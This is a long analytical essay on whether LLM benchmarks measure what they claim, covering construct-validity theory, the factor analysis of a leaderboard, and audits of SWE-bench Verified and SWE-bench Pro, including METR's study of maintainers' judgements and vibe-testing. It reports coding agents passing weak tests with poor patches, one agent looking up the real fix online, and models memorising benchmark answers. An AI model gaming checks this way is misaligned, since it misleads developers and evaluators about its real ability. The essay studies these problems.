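Convergent evidence can mislead on its own. Suppose a developer has scores for 30 models on two reasoning benchmarks, A and B, and finds that they correlate at 0.6, which is respectable agreement for tests written by different people. The developer then adds a vocabulary test, V, and finds that A and B each correlate with it at 0.7, so each has more in common with the vocabulary test than with the other reasoning benchmark.

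If A and B agreed only because both depend on whatever V measures, they would correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The observed 0.6 is not much higher. The partial correlation gives the agreement that remains between A and B among models with equal vocabulary scores:

(r_AB − r_AV × r_BV) / √[(1 − r_AV²)(1 − r_BV²)] = (0.6 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.22

With only 30 models, the 95% range for this figure runs from about −0.16 to 0.54, so it could well be zero. The developer has evidence that all three tests share something, but very little evidence of a reasoning ability distinct from it, which isn't enough to justify labelling the benchmarks "reasoning".

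The reasoning benchmarks might still deserve their name, because noise lowers correlations and may lower some more than others. Suppose real differences between models account for 64% of the variation in scores on each reasoning benchmark and 95% on the vocabulary test. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' shares corrects for the noise. A and B then correlate at 0.94, slightly more than the 0.90 at which each correlates with V, although the three tests would be nearly interchangeable. To find out whether the benchmarks measure reasoning, the developer could lengthen them and add a reasoning test that uses hardly any words. As Cronbach and Meehl warn, one can't tell from an unexpected correlation alone whether the fault lies in one test, in the other, or in the idea of the construct.

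### What makes a test valid

Researchers disagree about how much such correlations could establish. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of validity from psychology and argues that work on LLMs should adopt the oldest.

That account comes from Cronbach and Meehl, who held that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of lawful relations, which they called a nomological network. Reasoning, for instance, is the ability that helps people continue number sequences and solve syllogisms, goes along with good working memory, and has little to do with emotional intelligence. A test measures reasoning if its scores show the relations the network predicts. Benchmarks A and B fail if reasoning is distinct from vocabulary in the network.

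Samuel Messick and Michael Kane instead treat validity as the strength of the argument for interpreting or using a score in a particular way. Messick included the ethical consequences of using a test in that argument. On this account, nobody can call A or B valid without saying what it is for. A company might have good grounds for using their scores to choose a model that summarises reports, but none for advertising "human-level reasoning".

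For Denny Borsboom, a test is valid if the quality exists and differences in the quality cause the differences in scores. On this view, validity does not depend on the test's purpose or its fit with a theory. The developer would have to find out whether the models have anything that deserves to be called reasoning, and whether it produces their answers to A and B.

Freiesleben thinks this is too much to expect of research on LLMs. Nobody has made clear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning, as opposed to behaving in ways that resemble it. Researchers who trace behaviour to parts of a model have so far mostly explained narrow abilities, such as locating Paris or adding two numbers. A defender of the causal account could accept this and conclude that nobody should talk of measuring reasoning in LLMs yet. Freiesleben replies that words like "reasoning" are useful for describing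 and predicting what models do, whatever their metaphysical status. The defender could also say that reasoning in an LLM is the behaviour itself. But doing well on one kind of task doesn't cause a model to do well on another, so the account would no longer involve causes, only a pattern of correlations, much like a network.

The complaint against Messick and Kane is that their account gives little help in defining "reasoning". Kane accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a network. The accounts can therefore be combined, using a network to define the construct and an argument to justify how the benchmark is used.

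Networks are also practical for LLMs because a developer can easily run another hundred tests on the same model, whereas psychologists find it hard to test the same people on many different constructs. Freiesleben recommends setting out the network before writing any benchmark. Researchers would then build a test for each narrow task, average the task scores into a score for reasoning, and check whether that score correlates with other abilities as predicted. Freiesleben proposes basing the network initially on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and a single general factor at the top. Starting from a human theory keeps the technical meaning of "reasoning" close to what users will take it to mean.

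Borsboom objects that a network does not pick out any one quality. In a passage Freiesleben quotes, he and his co-authors write that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size," because some other quality might produce the same pattern. Larger LLMs, for example, tend to do better at almost everything, so tests of reasoning, memory and vocabulary would correlate even if no separate abilities produced the scores. Freiesleben answers that if reasoning does cause the scores, the predicted correlations should appear, so a benchmark that lacks them fails on either account. This is a good defence of using networks to reject labels, but a much weaker reason to accept one, because a benchmark can show every correlation the theory predicts even if something else causes them.

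Researchers also have to decide what to do when scores and theory conflict. Some studies suggest that LLMs can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, abilities that go together in people. Either the benchmarks are poor or the human theory doesn't fit LLMs, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first. But a researcher who always blamed the benchmarks would never learn that the theory was wrong. Psychology offers limited guidance here. According to Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity with networks, so nobody knows how valid many popular psychological measures are.

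### Looking for separate abilities in 4,395 models

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns (2025) looked for the abilities behind scores on a public leaderboard of open models. The data cover 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of multiple-choice problems. One task is to detect sarcasm, and another is to keep track of objects as people swap them.

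Kearns started from the standard tool in psychology, the latent factor model:

B = LF + E

B is the table of scores, with a row for each task and a column for each model. F contains each model's level on a few hidden abilities, L contains how much each task depends on each ability, and E contains whatever is specific to a task or due to chance. A computer estimates L, F and the size of the errors from B alone. If two tasks measure the same ability, both should have high values for it in L (convergent validity), and a task that measures something else should have a lower value (discriminant validity).

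Psychologists designed this tool for people, but the models range in size from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Kearns therefore made two changes. The hidden abilities now depend partly on the logarithm of a model's parameter count. Scores now follow an S-shaped curve as ability increases, instead of a straight line, starting at the level of random guessing and flattening out near 100%.

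With the standard tool, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared, and it tracked model size. An earlier study had found a similar factor and named it "Artificial General Ability". Both changes together replaced the large factor with three smaller ones, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Simple counting and parsing tasks relied most on one of these. Another mattered for multi-step reasoning and for tasks that need a feel for meaning, such as those involving sarcasm. The smallest was present mostly in the largest models and mattered for tracking a changing situation over many steps. Kearns concludes that "Artificial General Ability" was largely a stand-in for model size.

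Kearns's comparisons only partly support this. A version with the S-shaped curve but without model size produced almost the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. So the curve seems to have split the large factor, and allowing for size added little. Adding size made the overall fit slightly worse, though it improved two measures that penalise needless complexity. All three factors still rose with model size.

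Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict the strongest models' scores on a task left out of the analysis. The new method had a lower average error than an existing one, 1.16 against 1.47, and did better on 12 of the 19 tasks. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task, in which the model works out when someone could have gone somewhere.

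The thesis gives some reason to doubt the approach of starting from a human theory. Kearns reports that Ilić and Gignac tried in 2024 to sort leaderboard tasks by the abilities in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. They could not get an acceptable fit, and settled for the general factor plus one other that mixed reading and writing with specialist knowledge. Kearns argues for working out LLMs' abilities from their own scores. Freiesleben expects the human theory to need revision but would still start with it, because it uses words that users understand. The failed fit weakens the case for the theory as it stands, though the leaderboard's tasks were not written to test it.

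The three factors are far from established as abilities. Kearns interpreted them after seeing the results, and the names fit the tasks loosely, since film recommendation and counting fall under the same factor. The 4,395 models may not be independent cases either. Kearns kept every model with complete results, whereas Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591 to remove redundant ones. The factors may not carry over to open-ended work, because the tasks come from one collection and are all multiple-choice. The analysis also has no bearing on conduct, because BIG-Bench Hard does not test whether models behave as their users intend.

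### The missing definition

Statistics cannot help much if nobody has decided what the quality is. Wallach and colleagues divide measurement into four levels, adapting a framework from political science:

1. The background concept is everything that people might mean by a word such as "demeaning".
2. The systematized concept is an explicit definition that states which observable signs count and how to combine them.
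3. The measurement instruments are the practical means of finding those signs, such as guidelines for annotators, classifiers and scoring rules.
4. The measurements are the results, such as the count for one piece of text.

Anthropic's measurement of sycophancy fits this scheme. People use the word for flattery, giving in under pressure and much else. The four criteria Anthropic chose, such as holding a position under challenge, are the systematized concept. The classifier that applies them is the instrument, and its verdict on each conversation is a measurement.

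Wallach and colleagues argue that developers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instruments without writing down a definition in between. They cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping. Both offer a broad description of a stereotype and leave paid online workers to apply it. One worker may count a true generalisation as a stereotype while another does not, and the final score mixes their answers.

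A written definition also lets more people take part, because most users cannot inspect a classifier but can object to a sentence that states what it is supposed to find. It helps show what people disagree about, too. If two employees differ over how hard a model should press someone who has decided to resign, they disagree about the definition, and a more accurate classifier would not settle the matter.

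Bean and colleagues checked how often benchmark papers define what they measure. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, and kept the 2,189 that contained "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model". GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, removed the plainly irrelevant ones, leaving 522. The 29 experts narrowed these to the 445 they reviewed. One expert answered a set of questions about each paper, and a second sorted the answers into categories.

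They found that 78.2% of the papers define the quality they measure, but 47.8% of those definitions concern a quality whose meaning is contested, such as "harmlessness". Together, these shares imply that only about 41% of the benchmarks have a definition that most researchers would accept. When choosing items, 12.3% of the benchmarks rely entirely on data that happened to be available and another 27.0% do so in part, while 17.1% use random sampling for at least some items. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offer any evidence of construct validity. Only 35.2% compare their results with another benchmark for a similar quality, which is the minimum for any claim of convergent validity.

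These percentages are less exact than they look. Two experts independently reviewed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper also puts the share of benchmarks that reuse existing data at 42.6% in its results and 38.2% in its recommendations, though the two figures seem to use different categories. Still, no plausible correction would raise the 35% to a comfortable majority. A bigger limitation is that the review covers conference papers and leaves out tests that companies build and use privately, so it doesn't show how well developers define the qualities they check before a release.

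Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, to be a generally valid measure of performance in that subject. According to the GSM8K paper, the difficulty comes from reading comprehension and logical reasoning together, but the score doesn't separate the two. Models also do significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because some of the originals were in their training data. A high score is therefore fair evidence of skill at school mathematics, but much weaker evidence of logical reasoning.

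### Ranking models without a construct

Many practitioners would say none of this matters much to them. Wallach and colleagues report hearing that current evaluations may be flawed, "but they kind of work and everyone uses them". A developer choosing between two versions of a model needs to know which is better, and a test can show that without measuring any construct.

There are good arguments for this. The employer with the blocks was in the same position, and Cronbach and Meehl saw nothing wrong with that. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that a test that fails to measure reasoning can still support narrower claims. If a model solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, we can reasonably expect it to answer linear algebra questions from a textbook too, but we need far more evidence to claim that it reasons like a human expert.

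*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) treats every conclusion from a benchmark as a score plus a set of assumptions, with more ambitious conclusions needing more assumptions. Concluding that a model will do as well on new items from the same source requires a large, representative test that is independent of the model. Extending that conclusion to other benchmarks also requires evidence that performance holds up when the data and the scoring change. Extending it to the task itself requires that the benchmark capture what the task involves. Anyone who acts on the score has to assume that it reflects what they value, that it is fair to different groups, and that relying on it does no wider harm.

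They apply this to ImageNet, a test in which models name the object in a photograph. Its scoring is odd in places. A model may give five answers and gets full credit if one matches the label, so it can score perfectly on a picture of a miniature schnauzer even if its other answers include "pirate" and "shovel". Absolute scores on ImageNet are a poor guide to performance on other sets of pictures, but models rank in largely the same order. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that the rankings are good enough to track engineering progress, so the practitioners are mostly right about image classification.

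The developer still has to be able to check that a ranking predicts something. Researchers trusted ImageNet's rankings because they could compare them with rankings on other labelled pictures. Developers can't do this for advice about resigning, because there is no agreed measure of which model did better. Cronbach and Meehl add that a test needs a construct once people use it to predict behaviour in new situations, where its accuracy is unknown. They had in mind a counsellor facing an unusual client, but a developer releasing a model to millions of strangers is in much the same position.

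Rankings on different tests may also agree partly because larger models are better at most things. Across Kearns's 19 tasks, the average rank correlation between two tasks was 0.64, falling to 0.48 once Kearns allowed for model size. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.64 means that two tasks put a random pair of models in the same order about 73% of the time. At 0.48 the figure is about 67%, and chance would give 50%. The lower correlation is the one that applies when a developer compares two versions of the same size. Those versions are also likely to be more alike than a random pair, which makes their order even harder to predict.

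Some decisions depend on more than how the candidates rank. If one candidate agrees too readily with users in 5% of conversations and the other in 10%, the developer knows which to prefer. But whether 5% is low enough to release the model depends on what the classifier counted as agreeing too readily, and therefore on the definition of sycophancy behind it.

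## How coding benchmarks compare with maintainers' judgement

Programming experts routinely make decisions about the same kind of work that coding benchmarks grade, whereas a benchmark of good advice has no agreed right answer to be checked against. Outsiders can propose a change to an open-source project by sending a pull request, which contains the changed code (a patch) and an explanation, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. Researchers can therefore give maintainers patches that have passed a benchmark and count how many they would merge. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, did this in March 2026 with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark whose scores had become standard in announcements of new models.

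### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, consists of bug reports and requests ("issues") that 12 open-source Python projects had already resolved. Each comes with the pull request that resolved it, which includes unit tests, short programs that run a piece of the code and check the result. As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains, a model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. When the model has finished editing, the grader runs two sets of tests, and the patch has to pass all of them. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass on the human fix, so they should show whether the model has resolved the issue. The PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the human fix, and are meant to catch anything the patch breaks.

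The projects' developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so a different good fix may fail them. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user complains that a setting called "copy" does nothing. The hidden test passes only if the code warns that the setting will be removed, in the exact words the developers agreed on while discussing the pull request, so a model that made the setting work instead would fail.

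OpenAI tried to remove such tasks. It had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks, with three rating each one, and discarded any task that even one of them considered seriously flawed. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one.

### What maintainers thought of patches that passed

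METR recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx (which generates documentation) and one from pytest (which runs tests). Their projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks. The four maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, 265 of which had passed the hidden tests. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of GPT-5 and four Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch, and asked them to review it as they normally would and either accept it or request changes. Unlike in a normal review, they could not run their projects' usual automatic checks, though they knew the patches had passed tests. METR also asked them to overlook any missing tests in the patches, which favoured the models.

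Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by this baseline. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted figure is 34/68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests.

After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below their test score, with a standard error of 2.7. The unadjusted gap was 34.9 points. One can work out the averages behind these gaps. Let t be the share of tasks on which the models pass the tests, and m the share on which maintainers would accept the patch, counting patches that fail the tests as rejected:

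t − m = 0.349

t − m/0.68 = 0.242

This gives m ≈ 0.23 and t ≈ 0.58, so in 100 tasks the models pass the tests on about 58, and maintainers would accept the patch on about 23, or 33 after the adjustment. Maintainers rejected about 60% of the patches that had passed the tests, or just over 40% after the adjustment. METR's summary describes the adjusted share as "roughly half".

The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% margin is about 13 points either way, and METR's standard error doesn't include this uncertainty. But the true baseline would have to be around 40% for the gap to disappear, which is well outside that margin. Dividing by the baseline also assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they accepted 10% of bad patches, a raw acceptance rate of 34% would correspond to 41% good patches rather than 50%, and the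 gap would be wider than METR reports.

Maintainers rejected some patches because they did not resolve the issue, contained bugs or broke other code. They rejected others that worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also judged that more of the patches it got past the tests failed at the basic task. Claude Opus 4's patches were hardly more acceptable overall than 3.7 Sonnet's, but on many tasks where 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, Opus 4 failed only on code quality. Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality, and GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Claude models'.

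To check whether maintainers were rejecting patches only because they lacked finishing touches, METR also counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The unadjusted gap shrank to 23.8 points. But about 85% of the human patches also met this lower bar, and after adjusting for that, METR got much the same result as before.

The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it's impossible to tell whether pytest has higher standards or just had a stricter reviewer.

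METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt at each task, whereas human contributors usually get feedback and try again, and METR thinks better instructions could resolve many of the quality complaints. The tasks were also small, and the human fixes changed about 17 lines on average.

The study is much weaker evidence about progress. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a slowdown. *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, nevertheless interpreted the data as showing a year without progress. One reply pointed out that the data stop before the release of Claude Opus 4.5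 and 4.6, when many programmers noticed a jump in quality.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated METR's comparison with models from 2026. The closest is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote its 150 tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task, and set out what a patch would need before they would merge it (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A patch that misses an essential requirement scores zero. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

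In one of these tasks, the model has to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the other lines directly. The user sees the same text, so a test of the program's output would pass. But if someone later changes where the function sends its warnings, the first line will go to one place and the rest to another. The maintainer had made it an essential requirement that the whole warning go through the function, so the patch failed.

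FrontierCode can't measure how well its scores match maintainers' decisions on new patches, because maintainers wrote the criteria but software applies them, partly by using an LLM to grade the output. Cognition claims 81% fewer errors than a rival benchmark, but describes this in one place as fewer bad patches accepted and in another as fewer mistakes in either accepting or rejecting patches. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* rates the benchmark "Not enough info" and notes that Cognition's leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0.

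Work on security bugs suggests that newer models still pass weak tests with poor patches. According to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026), researchers at Northwestern University gave AI agents 112 real bugs and first checked only whether the program still crashed. They then ran the tests the projects' maintainers had written for the real fix. The newest Claude model they tried stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the maintainers' tests only about 61% of the time. One patch for PHP, a programming language, stopped a crash by rejecting any unusual input, including input that PHP is supposed to handle. Better tests caught that patch, but such tests would not have caught the split warning in FrontierCode.

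### Tests that reject correct work

In its main analysis, METR assumed that every patch that failed the hidden tests was rightly rejected. A small check supported this: maintainers found a wrongly rejected patch on only one of 27 issues. But METR had not picked those patches at random, and even if it had, one in 27 would be consistent with a true rate as high as 19%.

OpenAI had looked for this error on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and a further team checked any problem they raised. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

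- 35.5% had tests that insisted on details of the original fix which the issue didn't call for.
- 18.8% had tests for features that the task description didn't mention.
- 5.1% had other faults.

In a task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions. A model that solves the problem with a function called anything else fails before its solution is tested. In another task, the original pull request fixed three bugs and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

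OpenAI's audit found faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it examined. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* wrongly applies that figure to the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose those tasks because a strong model struggled with them, and unfair tests are one reason a model might struggle. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. There may be more among the tasks it didn't examine, but 16% already exceeds the 5–10% that Epoch AI had previously estimated, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. All of the faulty tasks had passed a screening in which a single objection was enough to remove a task.

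If no model could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best models had reached 80.9% by the time of the audit, after gaining only six points in six months. The benchmark was running out of tasks that a model could fairly be expected to solve, which someone looking only at the scores might have mistaken for a slowdown in AI programming progress.

### Fixes that models remember

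Some models passed tasks that should have been nearly impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them, or 6.2% of the 500-task test. One task, from the website-building toolkit Django, has tests that require a new setting called `edit_only`, which the task does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to Django adding a setting with this name around version 4.1. Django's code and release notes are public, so information about the fix was probably in the model's training data.

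To find out how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the answers and could take up to 15 turns to elicit them. Judge models looked for recalled details and checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed them. All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks or fixes. GPT-5.2 wrote out the correct change to Django's login code from a fragment of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID to give details of the description and the fix.

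OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it was in a model's training data, and stopped reporting scores. The Decoder points out that OpenAI might have had a strategic motive, because contamination can make rival models look better. But OpenAI's own model was among those that had memorised fixes, and anyone can check the Pylint test. The published examples establish that some of the tasks were in the models' training data, but not how many points this added to any model's score.

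An agent with the right tools can look up a fix instead of remembering it. In the Northwestern study, one agent with web access found the real fix within its first four actions and later cited the page. Another found a similar fix in the project's history and copied it almost line for line, as a human programmer might reasonably have done. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it blocks network access and deletes each project's history after the issue.

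### The replacement had the same faults

OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the benchmark's public tasks come from projects with licences that should discourage companies from training on the code, and that others come from start-ups' private code. People also wrote a list of requirements for each task so that models would not have to guess what the tests required. The best models initially scored around 23%.

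The day after OpenAI's recommendation, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* appeared on LessWrong. It reports an audit of 100 random tasks, which its author carried out with help from Claude. Many of the tests barely checked the requested feature. One task is to let users register without an email address, but its tests always supply one. In another, the developers had written an "is not one of" check that did the same as "is one of", and only noticed later. The benchmark had copied their original tests, so a model has to make the same mistake to pass.

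OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks in the public set as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher examined these and judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the whole set. Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Neither count includes faults in the 445 tasks the filter passed.

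By then the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which could not have happened if all the broken tasks were impossible. That score means the best model passed 587 tasks, but the engineers kept only 482, so it must have passed at least 105 that they considered broken. Some of those were easy to pass, since the engineers chose tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. At least 36 others had a different main fault, such as a test that requires an unstated detail. The model may have guessed the detail from the surrounding code or remembered it, or the engineers may have been too harsh.

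In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every published leaderboard come with an audit trail. This would include audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. Readers could then at least have seen how much of the 80.3% came from tasks that reviewers considered sound.

### Which way each fault moves the score

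Tests that accept bad patches raise a score, and tests that reject good ones lower it. Suppose a model writes a good patch for a share q of the tasks, and the tests accept a share f of the bad patches and reject a share r of the good ones. Its score is then

S = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)f

If the tests pass 30% of bad patches (f = 0.3) and reject 10% of good ones (r = 0.1), a weak model that gets 30% of the tasks right scores 48%, and a strong model that gets 90% right scores 84%. The benchmark overstates the weak model's performance by 18 points and understates the strong one's by 6, so a real difference of 60 points appears as 36. As a model improves, it writes fewer bad patches that the tests could wrongly pass and more good ones that they could wrongly reject. This may be why complaints about SWE-bench Verified changed as models improved, although f and r may differ between models.

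A model can also score higher because it has memorised the answers. A memorised patch may be good and deserve to pass, but passing is then weak evidence of how the model would handle the unfamiliar issues that users will give it. Memorisation can also give a model an unfair advantage when a test requires a name that the task doesn't mention. A model that has memorised the original fix can pass, while an equally skilled model that hasn't will fail.

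The faults a study finds are likely to depend on how it chose its sample. METR reviewed mostly patches that had passed the tests, so it could find bad work that the tests had accepted. OpenAI's February audit started from tasks that a model often failed, which tends to reveal tests that are too strict but not those that are too lenient. Neither study alone is enough to tell whether SWE-bench Verified overstates or understates a model's ability on balance. For the older models in METR's sample, the evidence suggests that it overstates ability, since few wrongly rejected patches turned up. It's less clear for newer models, which scored close to the benchmark's ceiling.

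### Whether a merge is what developers want

This comparison treats the maintainers as right whenever they disagree with the tests. Like people doing vibe checks, they can object to faults that no fixed rule covers. But they also rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged.

Maintainers' decisions also depend on the circumstances. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports on 25,264 pull requests that agents opened between May and July 2025. Projects merged about 80% of them, roughly double the rate at which METR's maintainers accepted patches that had already passed tests. In most cases a single developer reviewed the agent's work, and often that developer had also requested it and tidied it up before merging, whereas METR's maintainers were judging finished patches from an unknown source. A company that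 wants its model to help a programmer working alone would need a different test from one that wants it to contribute unaided to a large project, though both could say they care about merges.

Maintainers also reject pull requests for reasons unrelated to the code. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that some maintainers refuse AI contributions on principle and others gave no reason except that the work looked AI-generated. Most closed the request without comment. METR tried to avoid this by hiding who had written each patch, though it accepts that maintainers may have recognised an AI's style.

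Maintainers also miss problems. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) looked at pull requests in which agents reorganised existing code. Projects merged 73.5% of them, including many that introduced new warnings from an automatic code checker and some with possible security problems that nobody had visibly discussed. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests from agents and 5,044 from people in the same projects. The odds that a merged request later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people. For example, if 10% of the human requests needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' would.

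Some problems with code only appear when someone has to build on it. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, gave agents sequences of three tasks from 50 real projects. They ran each later task twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier changes and once from the agent's own. The agents' completion rate on later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own work. The gap was 14 points when success also required all the earlier tests to pass. Part of the difference comes from plain mistakes, because two-thirds of the agents' starting points were already failing earlier tests.

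A merge is therefore another proxy, though usually a better one than a set of hidden tests. A maintainer reviewing a patch can't see how much harder the patch will make later work, or whether the agent ignored an instruction or deleted somebody's files while writing it. Data on later fixes and later tasks is closer to what a developer wants to know about the code, but it takes time to collect, and by then the company that made the model may well have replaced it.

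## How people judge a model by trying it

The maintainers in METR's study knew their projects well and had a definite decision to make about each patch. Most people who try a new model have neither advantage. They type in a few requests, read the answers and form a view of how good the model is. This is a vibe check, an informal judgement based on interacting with a model, without a fixed scoring rule.

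Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, call the practice "vibe-testing" and define it by what the tester is free to change, namely both the inputs and the criteria for judging the outputs. The tester doesn't have to write down either the prompts or the criteria. Other ways of using people to evaluate a model allow less freedom:

| Method | Who chooses the inputs | What counts as a result |
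|---|---|---|
| Vibe check | The tester, often while going along | The tester's overall impression |
| Red teaming | The tester, who is trying to make the model cause harm or break its rules | Each attack that works |
| Structured human rating | The organiser, who gives raters a set of items | Ratings on criteria the organiser has written down |
| Usage data | Users, for their own purposes | Clicks, return visits and other behaviour that the company records |

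The categories overlap a little. Red-teamers also improvise, but they know what they want to make the model do, so they can usually tell whether an attempt worked. A thumbs-down is usage data for the company, but the user who clicked it may have been comparing two models.

### What people try and what they look for

Itzhak and colleagues surveyed 51 volunteers recruited through social media. Nearly all had a technical background, 92% used AI tools daily, and 82% said they had vibe-tested a model. Nearly three-quarters typically try tasks from their own work, 65% compare the outputs of different models, and 45% give deliberately vague instructions to see how the model handles them. About half improvise their prompts each time, and only 10% have a consistent set.

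When asked what matters most in a response, 92% of these testers chose correctness, 59% chose clarity and 41% chose fit with their own way of working. So they are partly checking for correctness, as a benchmark does, but on their own tasks.

Of the survey respondents who answered the question, 86% had come across a model that felt significantly better or worse than its scores suggested. The published percentages fit 38 people out of 44. A single surprise in years of use is enough for a "yes". Respondents also rated how closely their impressions match published results, on a scale from 1 to 7. Half chose 5 or 6, and nobody chose 1 or 7. For many of these users, benchmarks seem to be a fair guide with some exceptions. The sample is small, and people who volunteer for a survey about vibe-testing are probably keener on it than most.

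To see how people test models, Itzhak and colleagues collected 40 public comparisons: 20 YouTube reviews, 10 Reddit threads and 10 blog posts or news articles. Each comparison had to name a model, describe at least one concrete input and include a subjective judgement. Two LLMs picked out the relevant passages and suggested ways to group them. The researchers then corrected the results and merged them with their own lists.

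They ended up with seven input dimensions, which describe what people choose to test:

- the type of task
- its complexity
- whether it has a real-world setting
- the role or audience the tester specifies
- how much the tester leaves unsaid
- how strict the constraints are
- whether the tester supplies material such as code or a document

The 11 output dimensions describe how people judge the answers. They include correctness, clarity, tone, fit with the user's work, how tiring the answer is to read, how much the model resists what the user wants, whether it answers consistently when asked again, and how human it seems.

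The researchers chose the 40 comparisons for variety, so the lists don't show how common each dimension is. But they help explain why two careful people can disagree about a model. The two may have seen different behaviour because one asked for a quick script and the other for help with a large codebase. Or they may have read the same answer and differed over whether a long explanation is helpful. More testing might settle the first kind of disagreement, but not the second, which is a matter of taste.

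### A vibe check with simulated users

Itzhak and colleagues then automated the process, with no real users in the main experiment. They wrote descriptions of four imaginary programmers, from a beginner to an advanced developer, and used language models for the rest of the process.

They took 100 short Python problems from each of two coding benchmarks. One problem is to write a function that checks whether two numbers differ at exactly one bit. GPT-5.1 rewrote every problem the way each imaginary user might have put it. The "beginner" asks for plain code, an explanation that assumes only basic Python, and a few small experiments to try. The "advanced developer" wants the finished code and a very brief note on how it works. Two models then answered each version, and judge models compared the answers from that user's point of view. If only one answer passed the benchmark's tests, it won automatically.

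The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from the same company, in comparisons on MBPP+, one of the benchmarks. As a control, the researchers also reworded the original problems without adding anything about the user.

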